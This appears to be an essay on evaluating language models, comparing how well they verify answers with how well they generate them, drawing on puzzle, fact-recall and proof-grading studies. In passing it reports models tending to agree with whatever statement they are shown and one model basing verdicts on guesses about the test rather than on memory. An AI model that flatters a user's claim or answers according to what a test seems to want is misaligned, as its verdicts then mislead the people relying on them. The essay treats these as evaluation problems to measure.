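# Testing what a language model can verify against what it can generate

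## Competence and performance, verifying and generating

Most evaluations of language models are generation tests, in which the model must answer a question itself. In a verification test, the model receives candidate answers and must accept them, reject them or choose among them. The same model can do well on one test and badly on the other, even when both use the same problems. This difference matters to engineers because many systems use a second model, or the same model again, to check a model's answers.

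The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must bring the whole stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short recipe solves it. To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the goal, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is L(*n*) = 2L(*n* − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1, so three disks take seven moves and eight take 255. Suppose a model fails to solve the eight-disk puzzle because it writes an illegal move somewhere in the middle of its list. The evaluator then shows it a different list, in which the fifth move puts a large disk on a small one, and the model correctly rejects it.

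That pair of results is invented for illustration, but published tests have recorded the failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had near-perfect accuracy with five disks (31 moves), and that models begin to fail at eight. With ten disks, Claude's first error often came only around move 100. The limit is higher for newer models but has not disappeared. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model solved the two easiest levels of the puzzle, but all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at the fourth.

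It is odd for a model to make a hundred good moves and then a bad one. Perhaps it has no general method and was using fragments of solutions from its training text, or perhaps it has the method and slipped while carrying it out. The score is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the score which one happened. Linguists and psychologists faced this problem long before there were language models to test.

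### What a system can do and what it does

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in concrete situations. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it is a poor direct guide to what the speaker knows. Chomsky therefore imagined an ideal speaker-listener, unaffected by memory limits and distractions, whose performance would directly reflect competence. For everyone else, the linguist has to infer the rules from the speech. Chomsky also warned that speakers' reports about their own competence may be mistaken, and the same caution applies to a model that claims it can solve a puzzle.

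The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, brought the distinction to machines. His examples show how similar two very different failures can look. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows perfectly well how to conjugate the verb. An English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge altogether. To tell such cases apart, developmental psychologists remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent thought for gravity, which might mean that they do not expect things to fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. So researchers took hands out of the test. They showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones. (This is close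 to a verification test: the infant only has to react to something that another person has produced.)

Removing an obstacle to performance does not always reveal a competence. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so one research project taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and gave him a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone concludes that after such a test we can feel safer in saying that the competence is missing. We still cannot be certain, because some other obstacle may always remain.

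Chomsky and Firestone both define competence as a kind of knowledge, and many people would deny that a program has knowledge. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), avoids this dispute by defining competence and performance relative to a task. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the task's standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under the right conditions. The preprint (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) called these "ideal conditions". The published version changed this to "fair testing conditions" because, as a footnote explains, a system could do well under "ideal" conditions by luck, for instance if the correct answers happened to be very common tokens. The older wording is good enough if luck is ruled out, so competence here means the capacity to meet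 the standard under ideal conditions, and performance means how well the system's behaviour meets it on a given occasion, under that occasion's constraints.

Performance can misrepresent competence in both directions. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with one student who cheats his way through an exam on material he never learned, and another who knows the material but fails because she is too nervous to think. Language models can also pass a test without the competence it is meant to measure, though not by deliberate cheating. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes two ways this happens. Test questions often appear in a model's training data, which is called data contamination. Even when the exact question is absent, the model may piece together an answer from similar ones, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati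 calls approximate retrieval. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a perfect score on three disks is weak evidence of competence.

Researchers pay less attention to the possibility that a model has a competence but fails to show it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models treat failure as proof of incompetence but do not treat success as proof of competence, whereas experimental psychologists draw inferences both ways. They suspect that this comes from a reasonable fear of humanising the machine. Their complaint has force, but evaluators also need to scrutinise every excuse for a failure as closely as every suspicious success.

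### Three things that can hide a competence

Anything outside the competence being tested that lowers performance is an auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish at least three kinds in language models.

The most familiar reason a model may fail a test of an ability it has is that the test adds another demand. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that models could match or beat average human scores on letter-string analogies, such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along.) Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a reshuffled alphabet. Scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general competence in analogy. Webb's group replied that the scores reflected poor counting, because the reshuffled version requires counting positions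 in an unfamiliar sequence, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

Who is right depends on whether counting along the sequence is part of analogical reasoning or a separate demand that interferes with it. Scores can't settle that, so the evaluator has to decide what the competence includes before running the test. Some demands are easier to classify. Almost nobody thinks that following a prescribed answer format is part of reasoning about other people's beliefs, yet a model can fail a test of such reasoning on format alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and adds that the probabilities the model assigns to alternative answers may still reveal the competence.

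A second kind of auxiliary factor is a limit on how much computation the model may use for the task itself. The usual remedy is a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Millière and Rathkopf compare it to pen and paper. They cite theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who showed that Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network. The model gets another pass with each token it writes. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The evaluator can often set the length of this chain, and setting it too short can make a model fail a task it would otherwise solve.

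Millière and Rathkopf give a demonstration with an experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, which does extra computation internally without writing it out. They gave it a sentence about someone who made small lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of computation, but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". This is only one example, but the model and the question stayed the same and only the amount of computation changed.

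Length limits can be hard to spot in a long puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi probably does not reach one at eight disks, which take 255 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests for language models, stops there, and its documentation describes that length as well within current context windows, the amount of text a model can handle at once. But each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Fifteen disks take 32,767, and a model that hits its output limit at move 20,000 fails even if its method is sound.

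Millière and Rathkopf call the remaining kind mechanistic interference. It arises inside the network when one process disrupts another that would have given the right answer. Their example is a small Transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which nine plus five makes two, as on a clock. The network memorised many of its training problems and also developed a circuit that computes the general rule. Even with that circuit, it scored worse on new problems because of the memorised answers, until a later phase of training removed them.

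Millière and Rathkopf answer the objection that a competence so easily upset is simply a fragile one by arguing that researchers can isolate the working circuit from the process that disrupts it. This is a fair reply for a small network with a single task. It remains mostly undemonstrated for large commercial models, since few people can look inside one and trace which circuit did what. An evaluator can rewrite a prompt or raise a token limit, but rewording a test will not reliably remove a conflict between two circuits.

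### Why checking might be easier than solving

One reason to expect a model to verify better than it generates comes from the study of human memory. Psychologists distinguish recall, which is bringing something to mind unaided, from recognition, which is seeing something and judging whether it is the right one. People usually find recognition easier. Someone who cannot remember an old classmate's name can often pick it out of a list immediately.

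The other comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP), so that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved it. A standard example is Sudoku, extended to grids of any size. One can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes and comparing the grid with the digits printed in the puzzle, but completing it may require a search.

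The first fact concerns people and the second concerns problems, so the evaluator has to measure whether checking is easier than solving for a given language model.

Claims about how hard problems are do not directly show what a language model finds easy. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) nevertheless assumes that a model can check a candidate answer more easily than it can produce one, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that models are aligned with most people. But a model can repeat a common belief about difficulty without finding checking any easier. P ≠ NP, if true, also describes what happens as puzzles get larger without limit, so it does not imply anything about one puzzle of a fixed size.

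Test problems can be very small. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used Sudoku grids with only 12 empty cells. It also used 3SAT, a logic problem in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. The 3SAT problems had at most eight variables, so a computer could easily try all the combinations, of which there were at most 256. The models still checked Sudoku, 3SAT and school mathematics well relative to how well they solved them. The advantage was smaller on questions of factual and specialist knowledge, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the fact that checking such an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. For example, seeing a proposed date doesn't much help a model that has no idea when a treaty was signed.

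The Tower of Hanoi does not fit the P and NP story, because a program that follows the recipe can write the list of moves with about as little effort as a checker needs to read it. The checking program in *BeyondBench* goes through the list move by move, confirming that each disk was on top of its peg and did not land on a smaller one. At the end it checks that the tower is complete and the list has the minimum length. The work grows with the number of moves times the number of disks. The model in the invented case had an easy time because the mistake came at move five, and a checker can reject a list after finding one illegal move, but must go through all 255 moves to rightly accept one.

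### Counting a verifier's mistakes and a generator's attempts

A verifier needs two error rates because rejecting wrong candidates is different from accepting correct ones. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct candidates it rejects. A model that answered "wrong" to everything would have caught the illegal fifth move as reliably as a careful checker, but its false negative rate would be 100%, with a false positive rate of zero.

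*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) tested whether models could distinguish correct solutions to olympiad mathematics problems from solutions containing an obvious fallacy. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 called the fallacious solutions "correct" about as often as the correct ones, so their verdicts carried little or no information about the solutions. Newer models may well do better, but the result is a good reason to measure how often a model accepts both correct and incorrect solutions before trusting its verdicts.

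A language model can generate a different answer each time it is asked the same question. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and higher settings give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Lu and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7. Because answers can vary, one wrong answer does not mean that the model never gets the question right.

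Evaluators often sample several answers per question and report pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is correct. Pass@K can be far higher than the accuracy of a single answer. If a model gets a question right one time in ten and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

That figure overstates the model's ability in one respect, because it doesn't show which of the ten answers is the good one. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) cites earlier work by Bradley Brown and colleagues to show that models generally reach a correct answer given enough attempts, and that the difficulty then is picking it out. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model was fairly likely to produce the correct one, and on hard problems it often isn't.

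A verifier can pick out correct answers from a set of samples, but how well it does so depends on how often it rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. Suppose it sees 100 sampled answers, of which 10 are correct, and it rejects 10% of the correct ones and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. This raises the share of correct answers from one in ten to one in three, but most of the accepted answers are still wrong.

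## Deciding what to test and on which tasks

A model that fails a question may lack the necessary knowledge, or have it but be unable to retrieve it. It may also know a method but make a mistake while carrying out the steps, or write good and bad answers without being able to tell which are good. Comparing generation with verification can help distinguish these explanations, but the evaluator has to pick one beforehand and write down which results would count against it, because almost any pair of scores can be explained afterward.

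Test designers are often vague about which ability they are testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. The paper recommends splitting a compound ability into its parts and measuring each separately. If a reasoning test also requires world knowledge, for example, the evaluator should first test the model on that knowledge alone.

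### What would count against each explanation

The claim that a model lacks a piece of knowledge is easier to refute than to establish. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cannot name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The same model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, in which case it must have stored the fact.

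Calderon and colleagues built a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the answer and had it continue the sentence or answer a question about the missing part. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them reversed like the one about the Boardwalk. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

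The definitions account for some of this difference, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of the two tasks with the passage, but counted as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. The multiple-choice results are more persuasive. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models when the model had to supply the answer, but no harder when it could choose from four options.

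Sampling more answers does not always elicit a fact the model knows, so even a pass@1,000 of zero does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models. For 9% of the questions, the model never generated the correct answer, although a classifier trained on its internal activations ranked that answer above every wrong one.

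The opposite claim, that the model has the knowledge but cannot retrieve it, is hard to support if the model recognises the answer no better than chance. A test can also overstate how well a model recognises things. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether models recognised people's names and mixed in some invented ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of the invented names. A recognition test therefore needs invented items. If the model accepts them about as often as the real ones, the test has not shown any hidden knowledge.

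A model that fails the Tower of Hanoi may have the right method but make mistakes while writing out the moves. If so, it should succeed when software carries out the steps it specifies, and continued failure would count against that explanation. Showing the model someone else's list of moves is a poor substitute, because it can reject illegal moves using only the rules, without having a method for solving the puzzle.

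Finally, the claim that a model cannot recognise success is false if the model accepts correct candidates and rejects plausible wrong ones at rates well above chance. The wrong candidates must be plausible because a model with almost no information about France can still reject "Banana" as its capital.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic tasks

Some of these claims suit one kind of task better than another. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides the tasks used to compare generation with verification into factual, computational and aesthetic ones.

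In a factual task, the model must supply a fact, such as the capital of France, that the evaluator can look up. Recognising the answer is easier than recalling it, much as in human memory, and Davidson and colleagues add a reason specific to language models. A verdict is a choice between a couple of tokens, such as "true" and "false", while an answer can take many tokens, with a chance of error at each one.

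Researchers can sometimes find the training text behind a factual answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took 5 million documents from the training data of two models made by Cohere and estimated how strongly each document had influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. They found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They almost never found the answer to a mathematical question this way, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for the mathematical questions often demonstrated a procedure, such as how to calculate a slope.

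In computational tasks such as puzzles, mathematics and programming, checking an answer may take less work than finding one, but this depends heavily on the problem. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) uses the example of a hash, a short code that a program derives from a longer text. The obvious way to check a hash is to compute it again, which takes as much work as producing it. Finding a text that produces a given hash can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed text takes only one quick computation. According to the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

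Ground truth is usually available for these tasks too, often from a program that checks the answer. The relevant training data is harder to identify, because the model seems to draw on many scattered documents that show how to do similar things. This makes it difficult to rule out that a particular solution was in the training data.

In a factual task, the generation and verification tests depend on the same fact, so a difference between the scores is evidence about retrieval. In a computational task, solving may require a method that checking does not. A model that checks answers well but solves problems badly may lack that method, so the evaluator needs another test, such as running the steps in software, before attributing the failure to retrieval or execution.

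Aesthetic tasks are the hardest to test. Many people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) suggests that this is because a writer has to produce something both good and new, while a judge only has to assess what is already on the page. But readers can disagree about whether a poem is good, and any single verdict then contradicts one of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that in such cases, no verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same output can be right every time. The evaluator can still measure how often a model agrees with a panel of readers, but a low score may only mean that the model's preferences differ from theirs. Nobody has a good way to trace a preference for one sonnet over another to particular training documents.

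### What happens to an invented fact during training

It is very hard to estimate how often a model encountered a given real fact in training. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by making facts up. One was that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They used language models to generate 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias), with ten differently worded training sentences per fact.

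They then trained eight open models further on these sentences. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training never included the test questions. At intervals, the researchers tested whether each model could name the cure, accept Hoibalbali as the cure, and reject a wrong candidate. Because models tend to agree with whatever they are shown, the researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They also checked that the models had not started to accept Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria.

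In the acquisition phase, while the models were learning the facts, verification improved before generation in all eight models. For a time, a model could reliably judge facts that it could hardly ever produce. Davidson and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap, though other papers use the term for the accuracy gained by filtering a generator's answers with a verifier. The gap usually shrank as training went on, but the smaller Phi-4 model kept one throughout. The training loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

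In the continual learning phase, the researchers trained the models further on about 1,000 unrelated sentences of general knowledge. The models soon could no longer produce the invented facts. Their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained for longer on the facts.

In the updating phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a different answer. The models switched to the new answer when they had to produce one, but in verification tests they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the models never saw a sentence stating that the old answer was now wrong. Real news often omits this too, since an article about a new champion may not mention the old one. For any fact that can change, the old answer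 is therefore worth including as a wrong candidate in verification tests.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat generation and verification as distinct capabilities, but a single ability could also explain their results. Suppose the model has one association between the disease and its cure, which can be weak or strong. A weak association might be enough to get a yes-or-no verdict right, while writing the name takes a stronger one, because the name has to beat every other word the model might write. The model would then be able to verify the fact before it could produce it, and could still verify it after it could no longer produce it. After an update, the model could accept both the old and the new answer but would write only the one with the stronger association. On this reading, a model that verifies a fact but fails to produce it has some knowledge that it cannot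 retrieve.

### Settling an argument about basketball

The invented facts appeared late in the models' training, in short and unusually clear sentences. To see whether large commercial models show the same pattern, Davidson and colleagues used real facts from 2002 to 2024 with different amounts of press coverage. These were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the press covers widely, final scores of NBA basketball games, which get less coverage, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which attract little interest after a week. They asked one generation question and two verification questions about each fact.

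GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models did badly at both generation and verification where coverage was thinnest. With more coverage they verified better than they generated, and with still more they did well at both. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found no gap for one model on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest this is because the facts may have been so well covered that generation had caught up with verification.

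As an example of the middle stage, they imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of a 2013 NBA game, and that Alice is right. On games from this period, GPT 5.4 with low reasoning effort gave the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. If Alice and Bob ask it to verify both scores, and the two judgements are independent, it has about a 70% chance (0.80 × 0.88) of accepting Alice's score and rejecting Bob's.

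| Verdicts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects Alice's score and accepts Bob's | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |

The model picks a winner about 73% of the time, and in 97% of those cases the winner is Alice. If it answered yes or no at random, each of them would win a quarter of the time.

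Independence is a strong assumption. If the model has seen a lot about one game and nothing about another, it will tend to get both judgements right or both wrong. But given the two acceptance rates, Alice wins between 68% and 80% of the time and Bob at most 12%, however the judgements are related.

The same figures help show whether the model lacks the knowledge in the half of games where it fails to produce the score. The assumption least favourable to hidden knowledge is that the model judges perfectly whenever it can produce the score. Those games then contribute 50 points to each rate, so to reach 80% and 88% overall, the model must accept 60% of correct scores and reject 76% of wrong ones in the remaining games. Its balanced accuracy there (the average of the two rates) would be 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The original figures have margins of error of 5 to 7 points, so this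 advantage could disappear if all three were off in the unfavourable direction. An evaluator with the raw data can test this more directly by picking out the games whose scores the model got wrong and checking how well it verifies those scores.

When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, its average generation accuracy across the three datasets stayed at 45%, but it became more inclined to accept statements. It accepted 90% of correct statements, up from 82%, and rejected 61% of wrong ones, down from 64%. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped reasoning models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They compared thinking with no thinking, which may explain much of the disagreement. The facts also differed. A model can use related facts to work out an answer about Oasis, but it has little to reason from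 when asked for the score of a single game. The evaluator should use the same reasoning setting for the generation and verification tests and report it.

Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state in commercial models, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. The models were worse at rejecting a song that held the same position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting another song from the top ten. This resembles the result with invented facts, although a model that had learned only roughly when a song was popular would make the same mistake.

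### When a model declines to answer

GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, had an average generation accuracy of zero. On the less widely covered facts it mostly refused to answer, which Davidson and colleagues think was probably a deliberate choice by its developers. A scorer who marks every refusal as wrong cannot distinguish a model that cannot produce the answer from one that refuses when it is unsure.

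Models also differ in how readily they refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most often on lottery numbers, less often on basketball and least often on share prices, which is also the order of its performance from worst to best. Gemini 3 Flash never refused and gave wrong lottery numbers instead. The evaluator should record refusals separately from errors, and can repeat the generation test with an instruction to give a best guess.

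None of the models refused a verification question, so that test can show whether Nano could recognise answers it had declined to give. Apparently it could not. Nano accepted 49% of correct statements and rejected 29% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 39%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. (A score that low may point to another factor, such as trouble with the wording or the answer format.) Yet Nano's verification score is 39 points higher than its generation score, compared with a difference of 28 points for the full-size GPT 5.4, which could recognise many answers, so the raw difference is meaningless here without a correction for guessing.

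A model that always answers verification questions may also be basing its answers on guesses about the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a statement about lottery numbers from 2002 in one reply, reasoning that statements in such prompts are often accurate. In another reply, it treated the numbers as probably fabricated to test for hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods with confidence. Neither verdict is evidence about what the model remembers of the lottery.

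### Choosing a usable task

The evaluator needs to be able to mark every answer, including unexpected ones. Questions with one short answer are the easiest to mark. "Name a Dutch soccer player", an example from the verifier's law essay, has too many right answers for a list of famous players to cover. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) warns against asking a model to list the acceptable answers, because such lists often omit correct ones. An incomplete list makes both tests less accurate, since the scorer will reject some correct generations and may penalise the verifier for accepting them. For a puzzle with many solutions, a program that checks any proposed solution against the rules is safer than a list.

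Published figures need checking as well. Davidson and colleagues compared the share prices they used with other online sources and found fewer than 50 discrepancies, most of them tiny. Only ten of the models' errors fell on the affected dates, so the discrepancies could not have changed the results much.

The evaluator should be able to adjust a task's difficulty without turning it into a different task. The Tower of Hanoi gets harder with each added disk, and Sudoku with each added empty cell. For facts, the evaluator can move from well-covered events to obscure ones, as Davidson and colleagues did with their three datasets. Poems offer no comparable way to adjust difficulty.

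A factual task tests memory, so the fact may be old as long as the question is newly worded. In a computational task, however, a memorised solution lets the model pass without solving anything. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, and they recommend writing new questions where possible. Exam questions can also be unrepresentative. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score does not predict how well a model will do with awkward ones.

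Generating fresh puzzles by computer helps only if there are enough of them. *Mind the Gap* used 4×4 Sudoku, for which it had just 288 puzzles. The standard Tower of Hanoi offers even less variety, with a single shortest solution for each number of disks. The evaluator can add variety by starting from a random legal arrangement instead of a full stack. With eight disks, each on any of three pegs, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements.

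Both scores also need room to rise and fall. If generation is at zero, as with GPT 5.4 Nano, or both scores are close to 100%, the comparison cannot show much. A yes-or-no verification test has a floor of 50%, the score expected from guessing, so a score of 55% is nearly as uninformative as a generation score of 5%. A small pilot at several levels of difficulty will show where both scores are in range. The main test should then use new questions from those levels, because the pilot scores will partly reflect luck. It should also use enough questions to keep the margin of error small. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about 14 points with 50 questions and half that with 200.

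## Building the verification test

Unlike a generation test, which needs only questions, a verification test also needs answers to show the model. The score depends heavily on which answers the evaluator picks. A model may reject every obviously wrong answer but accept most subtly wrong ones, so it can score very well on one test and poorly on another.

### Where the candidates come from

The easiest source of test items is a multiple-choice exam, which supplies a reference answer and several wrong ones (distractors) for each question. But exam writers design distractors to catch people, and a model may not be prone to the same mistakes. Old exams may also be in the model's training data (data contamination).

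The evaluator can instead collect answers from other models and have experts mark them. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) did this with 435 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to 145 competition problems. The errors in such answers are ones that models really make, so they resemble what a verifier will face in use. However, expert marking is expensive, and the evaluator cannot choose which errors appear. If most of the bad solutions fail in the same way, the test gives little evidence of how well the verifier catches other kinds of failure.

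Corrupting a correct answer gives the evaluator more control. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, the American mathematical olympiad. They matched each part of a proof to the points it earns in the marking scheme, chose a target grade at random, and damaged the proof so that it deserved that grade. This produced 48 flawed solutions, each with a known defect. Because the reference solutions are public, a model that has memorised one may spot the alteration without following the argument.

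Ospanov and colleagues also automated the process by having Claude Opus 4.6 insert the errors, criticise its own work and revise it until it had approved the result twice in a row. The models they tested graded these proofs somewhat more accurately than the handmade ones, so an evaluator who has a model write the wrong answers may end up with an easier test. When experts graded 50 of the automated proofs, their grades were within one point of the intended one only 83% of the time, so someone competent has to check every corrupted answer.

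Finally, the evaluator can have a model verify its own answers. This makes sense if the model will have to check its own work, but it is a bad way to compare several verifiers, because each one is then tested on different answers.

### What the model has to reply

A yes-or-no verdict is the simplest format, and it gives both error rates directly. It suits a system that must decide whether to release an answer or discard it. But the verdict depends partly on the model's threshold for answering yes, so one model may accept far more answers than another that is equally good at telling right from wrong.

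Having the model choose among several candidates largely avoids this, since it has to pick one however low its confidence. The format suits a system that samples ten answers and keeps the best. But a model can choose well by eliminating the worst options, without being able to judge whether the remaining one is correct. To test whether a model would stop a bad answer, the evaluator has to let it reject all the candidates.

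A score allows partial credit, which suits long answers that are mostly right, but it also introduces disagreement among the human graders. Two experts graded the handmade proofs for Ospanov and colleagues on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to only 58% of the proofs, though they were within one point of each other on 85%. A marking scheme helps, but a model can follow it too literally and penalise an unusual but valid method. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) therefore tells the model to treat the scheme as advice.

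A reference solution changes the task even more. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. With the reference solution and marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, and without them the best model reached 0.53. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without them, apparently because they could not follow the extra material. An evaluator comparing verification with generation should normally withhold the reference solution, because the model doesn't have one when it solves the problem itself.

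A written critique takes the most work to mark, but it can show whether the model found the actual error. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end, noted small slips that an author could repair, and located the first fatal error, if any. Earlier benchmarks often labelled only the first error of any kind. Kong and colleagues object that a harmless slip often comes before the real failure, so labelling only the first error may miss what is wrong with the proof.

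The models had to give a verdict and explain it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each explanation with the experts' notes, and its grades matched human grades 96.7% of the time. Although gpt-oss-120b was a poor verifier itself, comparing an explanation with an expert's is much easier than finding the error.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
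|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

By this measure, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. A yes-or-no test would have given the model full credit for these. The percentages don't predict how well these models would check an average proof, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, had given inconsistent verdicts.

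The same models also wrote proofs for 245 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. These figures are uncertain because the specially trained verifier that marked the proofs makes mistakes. On 94 proofs held back from its training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. On 31 problems that appeared in both tests, the better generators tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they were hardly better at verification overall (0.21), partly because GPT-5.5 rejected so many valid proofs.

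### When generation seemed to outrun understanding

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, an influential early study, West and colleagues (2023) argued that models could be better at producing answers than at understanding them. They suggested that a model trained to reproduce expert writing can learn to write like an expert without the understanding a human expert would need first. They tested this in two ways. In the selective test, a model had to choose the right response to a task it had also answered in its own words. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about something it had generated.

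The language experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 13 datasets covering dialogue, summaries, common sense and similar tasks. In 10 of the 13, at least one model did better than people at generation but worse at selection, and in 7 both models did. The interrogative test also revealed some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years saving money and sketching designs for a house, then said that the architect among them had sketched the house once.

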